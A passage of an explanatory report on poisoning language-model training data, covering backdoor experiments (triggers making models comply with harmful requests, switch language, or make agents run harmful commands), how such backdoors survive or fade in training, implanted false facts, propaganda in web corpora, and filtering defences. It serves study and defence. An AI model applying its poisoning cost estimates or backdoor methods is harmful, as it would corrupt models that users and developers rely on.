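Souly and colleagues then poisoned fine-tuning data for two models, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. They wanted the models to refuse harmful requests as usual but comply when the trigger was present. For Llama, the success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, but the attack required more poisoned examples. The researchers could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish the details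 of its fine-tuning service.

One Llama model was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of which were poisoned. It then complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It behaved correctly on all requests without a trigger and on 93% of requests with a similar but incorrect trigger.

The researchers also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples in total, the success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned ones. They fitted a curve to these results, where $k$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n$ the total number, and ASR the attack success rate:

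$$\text{ASR}(k, n) = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

Without poison, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is almost zero. Each poisoned example makes the exponent 10% smaller, so the success rate gradually approaches 1. Solving for the number of poisoned examples gives

$$k = \frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\log(n/2)}{\log(1/\text{ASR})}\right)}{\log(1/0.9)}$$

The total number of examples appears inside two logarithms, so $k$, the number of poisoned examples needed, grows extremely slowly. For an 80% success rate, the formula implies that going from 1,000 total examples to 100,000 raises $k$ by only about 17%, which makes it nearly constant, as the paper's title puts it. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same results, so the formula is a poor guide to datasets much larger than the ones they tested.

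The training settings had a much bigger effect than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far the parameters move at each step. In tests with 1,000 examples, increasing it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5-turbo from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered. Spreading the poisoned examples evenly through Llama's training worked best. Putting them all at the beginning mostly failed because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor.

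### Backdoors fade under clean training

Further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Pythia models until the switch to German worked almost every time, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, but they compared only three mixtures and could not identify a rule. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

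In a related test, researchers gave Pythia five fully poisoned batches near the end of its pretraining and let it finish on clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training lowered it by about the same amount. The decline slowed as training continued, and the backdoor still partly worked at the end of the run.

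Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Just after the poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which might have revealed the attack. These mistakes soon disappeared under clean training, while the response to the real trigger faded more slowly. The poisoned model also scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks, so those scores would not have exposed the backdoor.

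Fine-tuning removed backdoors faster. A Llama model that was trained on all its poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning had almost no backdoor left after 100,000 clean examples. Souly and colleagues also trained the German-switching models on German questions with English answers to simulate safety training. This brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in Pythia, and below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo after only about 100 such examples.

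That test was favourable to the developer, because the new examples taught the opposite of what the backdoor did. Developers who don't know what an attacker planted may have no such examples. The presence or absence of opposing examples may also help explain why safety training removed the harmful-request backdoor that Zhang and colleagues tested, while their gibberish backdoor survived. Safety training directly opposes complying with harmful requests, but the clean fine-tuning data presumably contained nothing that showed the model how to respond to the gibberish trigger. Zhang and colleagues offer another possibility, that their models were too weak to learn the harmful-request backdoor properly. Those models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present.

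Model size may also affect whether a backdoor persists. Souly and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues, who deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that the backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models. The evidence doesn't support calling these backdoors permanent, but developers can't count on routine training to remove them.

### Larger models and harder behaviours

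Some accounts of the 250-document result stretch it beyond the models that the researchers tested. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* reported that the attack can disrupt models "regardless of their size". Davies and Gal (2025), who co-wrote the paper, used the phrase "regardless of model size or training data volume" in a summary with the same title as the paper. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, while developers now train on trillions. The announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, claimed only that the attack succeeded on every model the team tested.

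Anthropic limited the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *LLMs can be poisoned*, the company said it was unclear how far the trend would continue in larger models or whether it would hold for harder goals such as bypassing safety training.

Some of the models needed to test the first of these questions now exist. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a set of open English and French language models and reports that their developers deliberately poisoned the pretraining data, which ran to trillions of tokens. One trigger switches the language from English to French and another from English to German, each with 25,600 poisoned samples. That is about a hundred times the number in the 250-document experiments, so even a successful backdoor in these models would not confirm that 250 documents are enough at this scale. The developers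 intend the models for later research on attacks and defences.

The best evidence on harder behaviours comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted a backdoor that would make an AI agent run a harmful command on its user's computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents through fine-tuning, preference training and a final stage that rewarded them for completing computer tasks.

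With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the backdoor survived the whole process. The researchers let the agent try each task 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. For the largest model, the success rate was 92.7% when the trigger was text that might naturally appear in a user's request, and 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker had to insert. The rates were higher in larger models. With the natural trigger, they were 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. Because all three trained on the same amount of text, the increase came from model size rather than a change in the poison.

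The attack became much weaker with less poison. Hu and colleagues tested this on the largest model with the rare trigger, using one run for each amount. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack succeeded 20% of the time in the run they used for comparison. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, it succeeded 1.4% of the time. An intermediate amount gave 0.8%, so the small figures are noisy, but the fall from 20% is large. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in every model Souly and colleagues tested, so an amount of poison that is enough for one behaviour may be far too small for another.

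In this experiment, as in the one by Zhang and colleagues, the corpus stayed the same size, so the number of poisoned documents and the poisoning rate fell together. The result therefore does not show that an attack must poison a fixed share of the corpus. Testing whether the number or the rate determines success for complex behaviours would require varying the amount of clean text as well.

Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether the backdoors in their 250-document study survive realistic later fine-tuning and preference training, though Hu and colleagues credit the study with showing that they do. Even the agent experiment used an open training process and fairly small models, so none of the published results discussed here shows a backdoor surviving the full training of a commercial model.

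### From the web page to the corpus

The 250 documents in these experiments were already in the training data. An outsider would have to publish more than that, since developers discard most of the web text they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much more an attacker would have to publish by posting comments on other people's websites. The researchers added simulated comments to stored copies of web pages and ran the results through an open filtering process.

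They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages. When they replaced existing comments with poisoned ones, 71.9% survived the step that extracts plain text from a page, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13% of all pages. Getting 250 poisoned documents into the corpus would then mean trying about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues allow for uncertainty and put the figure between 100,000 and a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

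The attacker could not post anything on most of those pages. Someone who skipped them would need to comment on only about 6,300 pages, if the survival rates held and the crawler visited them all. But the estimate does not account for spam protection that is invisible in a stored page, and other developers may filter their data more strictly.

The type of poison also affects whether it reaches the model. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. The gibberish attack, which succeeded with 250 documents, is therefore one of the easier ones to disrupt. Planted claims are more likely to reach the model, but nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to make it state them as fact. Unlike a rare trigger, a false medical claim may have to compete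 with many accurate pages on the same subject.

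## False facts learned from poisoned text

When an attacker plants a false claim without a trigger, the model also trains on accurate text about the same subject, which works against the claim. A backdoor mostly avoids this problem because almost nobody except the attacker writes text containing the trigger.

### Competing with accurate text

Suppose a corpus contains $k$ passages that complete a certain sentence about a drug falsely and $m$ passages that complete it correctly. If the model gives the false ending a probability of $p$ and the correct one $1-p$, these passages add

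$$L(p) = -k\log p - m\log(1-p)$$

to the training loss, which is lowest when

$$p = \frac{k}{k+m}$$

For a rare trigger, $m$ is almost zero, so $p$ is close to 1 however large the rest of the corpus is. Adding 250 false passages about a common drug with 10,000 correct ones would raise $p$ to only 2.4%, but the same 250 would raise it to 83% for an obscure drug with 50 correct passages. Real models don't follow the formula exactly because they also learn from related text. Pages on how tumours grow count against the claim that lettuce cures cancer, even if they never mention lettuce. Still, the formula suggests that attackers have the best chance with subjects that few people write about.

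In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining language models on pairs of true and false statements, mixed in different proportions. When false statements made up 50% to 100% of the mix, more than 55% of the answers changed from correct to false. The answers changed suddenly during training, while overall performance stayed about the same. Nobody could control half of a whole corpus, but half of the web's text about one obscure fact may be only a few dozen pages.

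Much smaller amounts of poisoned text can shift a model's preference where there is no settled truth. Graf and colleagues estimated how many poisoned comments would reach a corpus, then pretrained models on data that included text always favouring one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another. They compared the probabilities each model gave to pairs of sentences that differed only in which company they praised. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's company in 52.5% of pairs. This rose to 63.7% when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, and to 71.5% when 0.1% were.

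Most of this shift disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. The 1.3-billion-parameter model then preferred the attacker's company in about 54% of pairs at either poisoning rate, compared with 51.3% for its unpoisoned counterpart. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the original shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. Zhang and colleagues had found that a similar attack still measurably affected finished chatbots with up to 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well planted preferences last in larger models.

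### Medical misinformation at 0.001% of tokens

Medicine is a harder target for an attacker because so much accurate text exists. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the sources of The Pile, a public training corpus, by how easily an outsider could add falsehoods to them. Most mentions of medical concepts came from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's collection of research papers and abstracts, which they classed as stable. But a significant share came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which anyone can publish. They also classed Wikipedia as stable, but acknowledged that a well-timed edit of the kind Carlini and colleagues described could still get through.

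The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to write fake articles that contradicted accepted medical practice. The model's safeguards did not stop them. Producing 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens each cost less than $100. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team made 150,000 in 24 hours.

They first trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on about 31 billion tokens each. One model's training data was clean, and in the other six, fake articles on general medicine, neurosurgery or medications replaced 0.5% or 1% of the data. They then trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens, using misinformation about vaccines at much lower poisoning rates.

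The researchers tested the models by having them continue short openings, such as the name of a medical concept followed by "treatment" or "risks". Clinicians read hundreds of the passages, without knowing which model wrote each one, and judged whether they could harm a patient. The lowest poisoning rate that caused a statistically significant rise in harmful passages was 0.001%. At that rate, 2,000 fake articles totaling about a million tokens increased harmful content by 4.8%. If that figure is in percentage points, it means about one extra harmful passage in every 21.

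The result shows that a tiny share of false text can make a model less safe on a whole subject, even though the corpus also contains accurate text. It doesn't show that 2,000 articles would make a model reliably assert one chosen falsehood, because the clinicians counted any harmful content. It also doesn't show whether the share or the number of articles matters, because the larger models all trained on the same amount of text. The 250 documents that produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues contained less than half as many tokens as the 2,000 articles, but that attack used a rare trigger.

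The researchers trained their own models, which were much smaller than GPT-4 or LLaMA 2, and never altered a commercial one. NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of them work, wrongly told physicians that the team had put misinformation into popular models such as these.

Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA, which test medical knowledge, and on the medical parts of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. These tests cover all of medicine, so few questions would touch a poisoned concept. Most of the tests also ask the model to choose from set answers, and a model can pick the right option about a vaccine but still invent a danger when writing freely about it. Small models with little medical ability may also score so poorly that they have little accuracy to lose.

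Even when a benchmark score falls, the false statements may not be the cause. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capital cities, and its MMLU score fell by 4.4 percentage points. A matched model trained on true statements about the same cities lost only 0.3 points less. When they repeated the test with statements about the spleen, the model trained on false ones lost 8 points, and the two models differed by 0.2 points. In both tests, the extra training itself caused nearly all of the drop.

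Alber and colleagues also tried three common ways to repair a poisoned model. They told it to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harm, gave it a relevant PubMed abstract with each prompt, and fine-tuned it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful output. However, the PubMed test drew on only nine different abstracts. The models also had no earlier training in following instructions or using supplied text, so a modern chatbot might respond better to these repairs.

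### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Since the tests and repairs had failed, the researchers instead checked the model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triplets such as "aspirin", "may treat", "headache". Their graph contained 416,302 triplets linking 21,706 medical concepts.

GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from a passage and writes each one as a triplet. A smaller model then finds the concepts and relation in the graph that are closest in meaning, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma". If the graph contains the resulting triplet, the claim passes. Otherwise, the check flags it as potentially harmful. The check reverses the result for negative claims, such as that aspirin does not treat a certain kind of stroke.

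The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. It classified 78.1% of all passages correctly. The false positive rate follows from these three figures. Let $h$ be the share of the test passages that were harmful. The harmful passages that the check flagged then make up $0.919h$ of the total, and the harmless ones it flagged make up

$$0.919h\left(\frac{1}{0.803} - 1\right) \approx 0.225h$$

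The correctly classified passages are the harmful ones it flagged and the harmless ones it passed, so

$$0.781 = 0.919h + (1 - h - 0.225h)$$

This gives $h \approx 0.71$. The harmless passages made up the other 29%, and the check wrongly flagged about 56% of them.

The researchers reported an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of flags that were right. That score looks less impressive because most of the test passages were harmful, so a check that flagged every passage would have scored about 83%. In ordinary use, harmful passages should be much rarer. If 100 in every 1,000 were harmful, the error rates from the test would mean 92 correct warnings and about 500 false ones.

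The graph itself could also be poisoned. An algorithm compiled it from PubMed papers and abstracts, so fraudulent research, including papers based on falsified datasets, could enter both the graph and the training corpus. The check would then pass the false claim that the model had learned. The graph still makes an attack harder, because getting a paper into PubMed is more difficult than publishing a web page. A developer could also use a graph that predates the attack, but it would flag new discoveries as false.

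The researchers tried a stricter source, a graph based on the US government's Unified Medical Language System, which links more than 200 medical vocabularies. It contained only about 11% of the true relationships they looked for, so a check based on it would reject most correct statements.

The check can still help by prompting a person to look again. It works the same way however the falsehood arose, so it can't distinguish a planted claim from an ordinary mistake.

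### Which false facts take hold

Alber and colleagues measured harm across whole subjects, but other researchers have implanted single facts, often hoping to use the technique to make AI systems safer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning. They had a language model write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents as if a false fact were true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on the mixture.

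The researchers did this separately for 24 false facts of four kinds. In another experiment, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to tell false statements from true ones. They always tested the probe on a fact left out of its training.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the probe detect it? |
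|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| Plausible event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

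Models learned plausible false facts best, and used them in tasks well beyond answering direct questions about them. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests mentioned the false temperature, but the answers tended to be consistent with it. Another language model classified the answers and excluded ambiguous ones, so the success rates cover only answers that clearly reflected either the true fact or the false one.

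The model also kept asserting most of the implanted facts when the researchers challenged it. Telling it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and asking it to reason from first principles made little difference. Four rounds of debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions usually didn't change its answers either. Longer reasoning didn't help in a separate test with Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before it answers. Qwen3-32B sometimes recalled that 350°F was the common advice and still chose 450°F.

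The models were more likely to reject false facts that contradicted basic knowledge. The model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when the researchers asked for errors in a text that stated it. That law conflicts with far more of the training data than a false fact about one golfer's decision does.

These experiments show what a model can do with a falsehood it has learned. They are weak evidence of how much text an outsider would need to teach it one, because the false documents made up half of the fine-tuning data and few of the other pages would have contradicted them. Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents spread a fact into the model's other answers better than paraphrases of a single description, so an attacker who posts the same sentence thousands of times may achieve less than one would expect from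 the number of copies.

Models held on to a false fact more firmly when they had learned it in training than when it was only in the prompt. When Slocum and colleagues put their most convincing descriptions of false facts in the prompt, the model used the facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a way to train models to accept whatever facts the prompt lists. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still gave in to push-back more easily than models that had learned the fact from documents.

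Labelling a claim as false does not reliably stop a model from learning it. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that stated a claim and denied it, and found that the models learned the claim as if it were true, an effect they call negation neglect. It occurred in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1, and also when the documents presented the claim as fiction. One false claim, described in the Ars Technica report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won Olympic gold in the 100 metres. Naming the real winner reduced the effect more than a bare denial did, but with corrections of this kind, the models still gave the false version 39.9% of the time on average across six claims. Fact-checkers who quote a rumour to reject it could therefore help teach it to models, although the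 experiments did not test this in a full pretraining corpus.

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu found that a model's answer to a direct question about a falsehood it was trained on is a poor guide to what the model does next. They trained eight models on 1,000 repetitions or variations of statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" for each of several countries. The models then played a guessing game in which eight cards each name a city, and the model answers seven questions about whether a country's capital is among four of them. A fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers and can correct for one mistake.

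When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, their answers led to the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of rounds. That was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than the rate for matched models trained on the true capitals.

Slocum and colleagues' models applied their false facts much more widely. The difference in training text may explain this, since varied documents show a fact in many settings, while a bare sentence gives little indication of how to use it. It may also matter that false capitals are implausible and that most of the models in the game were much smaller.

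Asking the models directly did not reveal every effect of the false training. With 500 statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet these cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in one model, and 12 of the 18 in the other, in which the clean model's answers led to the right card and the poisoned model's led to the false capital. The poisoned models also chose other wrong cities more often. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, while its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3. A model's answers could lead to a third city when some fitted the true capital and others the false one.

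Tian and Rizoiu also studied real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook users claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed with other text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text.

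Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others referred to 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so an auditor who searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the 15. To find out whether the number or the wording had caused the false story, the researchers varied each separately. Passages that mentioned arrests for arson led to the false story in 58.3% of answers, even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave 183 but described the charges accurately never led to it.

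Correcting the false facts was harder than direct comparisons suggested. The researchers took models that had learned false capitals and trained them on the true ones. The models then preferred the right answer in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, however, their accuracy was 10.8%, slightly worse than chance, compared with 88.4% for clean models given the same extra training. The result comes from three runs of one model. When the original training had included both true and false statements, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. A real corpus would probably contain both, so this milder result is more relevant.

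### Propaganda and protest on the open web

Many reports of poisoned chatbots describe false text that reached the model after training. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a writer who published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and placed himself first. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini and other chatbots were repeating it. Despite Schneier's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live web search, because developers don't collect a page, train a model on it and release the model within a day. Removing the page from the search results would fix the answer without retraining.

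The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Researchers from the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the network was engaged in "LLM grooming", which means publishing false stories so that language models will learn and repeat them. They described this as the network's "potential intent".

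The best-known evidence comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The Decoder reported that NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by a Moscow-based network, and that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. A chatbot could have learned a falsehood in training or just found it on a web page, and it's impossible to tell which from the answer alone. NewsGuard wrote in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests that the falsehoods came from search.

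In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own small test and found little evidence of grooming. They attributed the chatbots' occasional references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. False pages compete with accurate ones in search results, as they do in training data, and they do best when there are few accurate ones. The test was too narrow to rule out an effect through training, but neither study demonstrates one.

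DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for the Pravda network's articles in Common Crawl, a web archive used to train language models. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 had been in a single monthly crawl of about two billion pages, they would have made up only 0.002% of it, but they could be a much larger share of its pages on a subject few other sites cover. DFRLab concludes that the material will "almost certainly" skew future models, but its evidence shows only that developers who use Common Crawl could include the articles in their training data. DFRLab could not test the effect on a model, because the one it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, had trained on data from before most of the articles existed.

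DFRLab did find older propaganda in that model. In January 2023, the Russian state broadcaster RT published a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. When DFRLab gave the model the story's opening sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. This is good evidence that the article was in the training data, but it doesn't show that a chatbot built on the model would present the story as true. A model can continue a memorised text and still answer a question about it correctly.

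Being in the archive did not guarantee that the model would reproduce a text. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the material that DFRLab tried. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have seen them too few times to memorise them. Sites in Glassbridge, a Chinese-linked network, load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run, so the archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text. But the sites also carry paid press releases, which load without JavaScript and which Common Crawl archives properly. The model reproduced one of these almost word for word, an announcement by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN of a documentary about the Iraq War. Press releases often appear in several places, so the model may have learned it from another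 site.

Some website owners now publish false or meaningless text in protest at AI companies whose software copies their pages without permission. AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026) reported that an online group called r/PoisonFountain was supplying such software with misinformation and code containing subtle errors. The group aims to provide a terabyte a day by the end of 2026. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 250 billion tokens a day, close to the size of the training set of the largest model in the 250-document study. This target covers only what the group sends out, so it is not evidence that the text reaches a training corpus or has any effect through training or search.

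Another tool, iocaine, serves generated nonsense to unwanted scrapers. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) says the tool is meant to make scraping too expensive to be worthwhile, so it could succeed without changing any model's answers. Nonsense is also a poor way to teach a false fact, and rewriting web text before training would probably remove it, as Graf and colleagues found with gibberish.

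## Screening the data before training

Before training on web text, developers remove copies, drop pages that look like junk, and sometimes have a language model read or rewrite what remains. Most of these steps are meant to improve quality, but each may also remove some poisoned text. They matter most for text that was already false when first published, because a cryptographic hash can only reveal later changes.

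### 250 poisoned documents in 250 million

Suppose a corpus of 250 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that caused every model Souly and colleagues tested to produce gibberish. Suppose also that a filter catches 96% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It would discard 240 poisoned documents and about 250,000 clean ones, so only about one in 1,040 discarded documents would be poisoned.

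Having a person read every flagged document would be unworkable, but the developer can delete them all. This removes 0.1% of the corpus and leaves ten poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the gibberish experiments. False alarms are a much bigger burden in the medical check by Alber and colleagues, where each one means a person has to recheck a correct answer.

Deletion does this little harm only if the wrong flags are spread evenly across topics. A filter that wrongly flags most accurate pages about an obscure drug would delete the text that could counteract a false claim about it.

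An attacker can respond by planting more. If the filter catches a share $d$ of the poison, getting $n$ documents past it takes

$$N = \frac{n}{1-d} = \frac{250}{0.04} = 6{,}250$$

If this filter were added to the ordinary filtering that Graf and colleagues studied, and the two worked independently, an attacker would have to try almost five million web pages instead of 190,000, a 25-fold increase. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would still have to try about 160,000.

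The calculation assumes that every poisoned document has the same 4% chance of getting through. An attacker who can run the filter could discard the versions it catches and publish only those that pass. Then 250 poisoned documents might be enough again. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can do this with publicly released filters. A detection rate measured on old attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter will work against an attacker who has prepared for it.

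### Copies and oddities

Deduplication compares documents and removes those that match. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical process for pretraining data. The software first hashes each document to find exact copies. It then condenses the overlapping runs of tokens in each document into a short signature. Similar documents get similar signatures, so the software doesn't need to compare every pair. Finally, it counts the tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one likely match into the other. The developers accept some false positives in return for speed.

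Deduplication misses poisoned items that differ enough from one another. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested the removal of exact copies on a database of pictures and captions that a model searches, not on a training set. Removing copies greatly weakened an attack that reused the same picture, because only one copy remained, but had no effect on one that generated a new picture each time. When Graf and colleagues added deduplication to their filtering process, just as many planted comments survived. A comment is usually a small part of a page, so two pages with the same comment can still look like different documents.

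A finer check looks for short word sequences shared by many examples. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) describes an attack that hides fragments of a copyrighted text in many training examples so that the model will reproduce it. General-purpose defences failed, so the researchers built a filter that uses this check. Against the stronger versions of the attack, it removed more than 85% of the poison and less than 20% of the clean examples. A developer might accept that loss in a small fine-tuning set, but a 20% false positive rate would remove 50 million documents from the corpus in the example.

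Other filters remove text that looks unusual. Graf and colleagues tested a process that applies rules about length, symbols and repetition, then checks the language, then scores quality with a classifier. It discarded 94.5% of the pages with poisoned comments, close to the 96% in the example, but also 92.8% of the pages with ordinary comments. It removed most of the poison only because it removed most pages with comments of either kind.

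A more targeted defence, ONION, deletes words that make a text much less predictable to a language model, as a rare trigger word would. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *GradSentry* against four backdoor attacks on four sets of questions and answers. The backdoor still worked more than 80% of the time in 11 of the 16 combinations. ONION did worst when the trigger was a biblical writing style, where no single word stands out. ONION also made the model less useful. In one case, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 63% to 51%.

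### Traces inside the model

Poison that looks normal on the page may still stand out in the way a model processes it. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into an early and influential filter for image networks. A developer first trains a network on the suspect data and records the features $R(x_j)$ that it computes for each picture in a class. The next step is to subtract the class average $\hat{R}$ and find the direction $v$ along which the features vary most. Each picture then gets a score:

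$$s_j = \big((R(x_j) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

A network that has learned a backdoor responds strongly to the trigger, so pictures that contain it tend to lie far out along the direction $v$. The developer deletes the pictures farthest out along $v$ and trains again. In the original experiments, this removed many and often all of the poisoned pictures. The retrained network's error rate on pictures with the trigger was within one percentage point of a clean network's.

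The method fails if the poisoned pictures have ordinary features. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on classes that contained 100 poisoned pictures each. In most cases, all 135 pictures that the filter flagged per class were clean. At best, it found almost half of the poisoned pictures. The researchers had even specified which class to examine, which a real developer would not know.

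Spectral signatures also require a trained network and a set of classes. A language model that writes free text has no such classes, so some newer filters examine gradients instead. GradSentry, the filter that Zhao and colleagues developed for fine-tuning data, takes one example at a time and computes how the loss on it would change the model's output layer. This gradient is a matrix, and the filter measures how its strength is divided among its 16 strongest directions. If $p_j$ is the share in direction $j$, the score is

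$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

The score is close to 0 when one direction dominates and reaches 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tended to score higher than clean ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a clean example mostly strengthens what the model already does, while the model has to learn both the task and the response to the trigger from a poisoned one, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The filter plots the distribution of scores and discards every example that scores above the low point between the two peaks.

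With 10% of the data poisoned, GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations. The paper reports F1 scores instead of false positive rates, but when a filter misses nothing, one can be worked out from the other. If $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the data, then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{2(1-F_1)}{F_1}$$

The lowest F1 score, 69.7%, corresponds to a false positive rate of 9.6%. On three of the four datasets, the false positive rate was never above 0.6%. GraCeFul, an earlier method that groups examples with similar gradients, had the opposite weakness on the hardest dataset, where it flagged no clean examples but missed about a tenth of the poisoned ones.

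These are good results, but the test was fairly easy. Every attack made the same large change, teaching the model to end its answers with an invitation to click a malicious link. The researchers also poisoned at least 1% of the data, whereas the corpus in the example contains one poisoned document in a million. That is far too few to form a second peak, so the filter would have to use a fixed cut-off. Zhao and colleagues have not shown that the method works for pretraining. At their speed of 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, one machine would need two to five months to screen 250 million documents, and probably more because web pages tend to be longer than the questions and answers in the test.

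### Working back from a bad output

Another approach, data attribution, starts after a model has produced a bad output. It analyzes the model and its training data, then ranks the examples by how much each contributed to that output. Koh and Liang adapted influence functions for this purpose. The developer then removes the top-ranked examples and retrains the model.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several methods for finding the training examples responsible for a backdoor, starting from a prompt that triggered it. The models were fine-tuned with 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. Methods that compare gradients performed poorly because the poisoned examples were so similar to the clean ones. A new method that also uses the model's internal representations ranked the poisoned examples at the top with nearly 100% precision.

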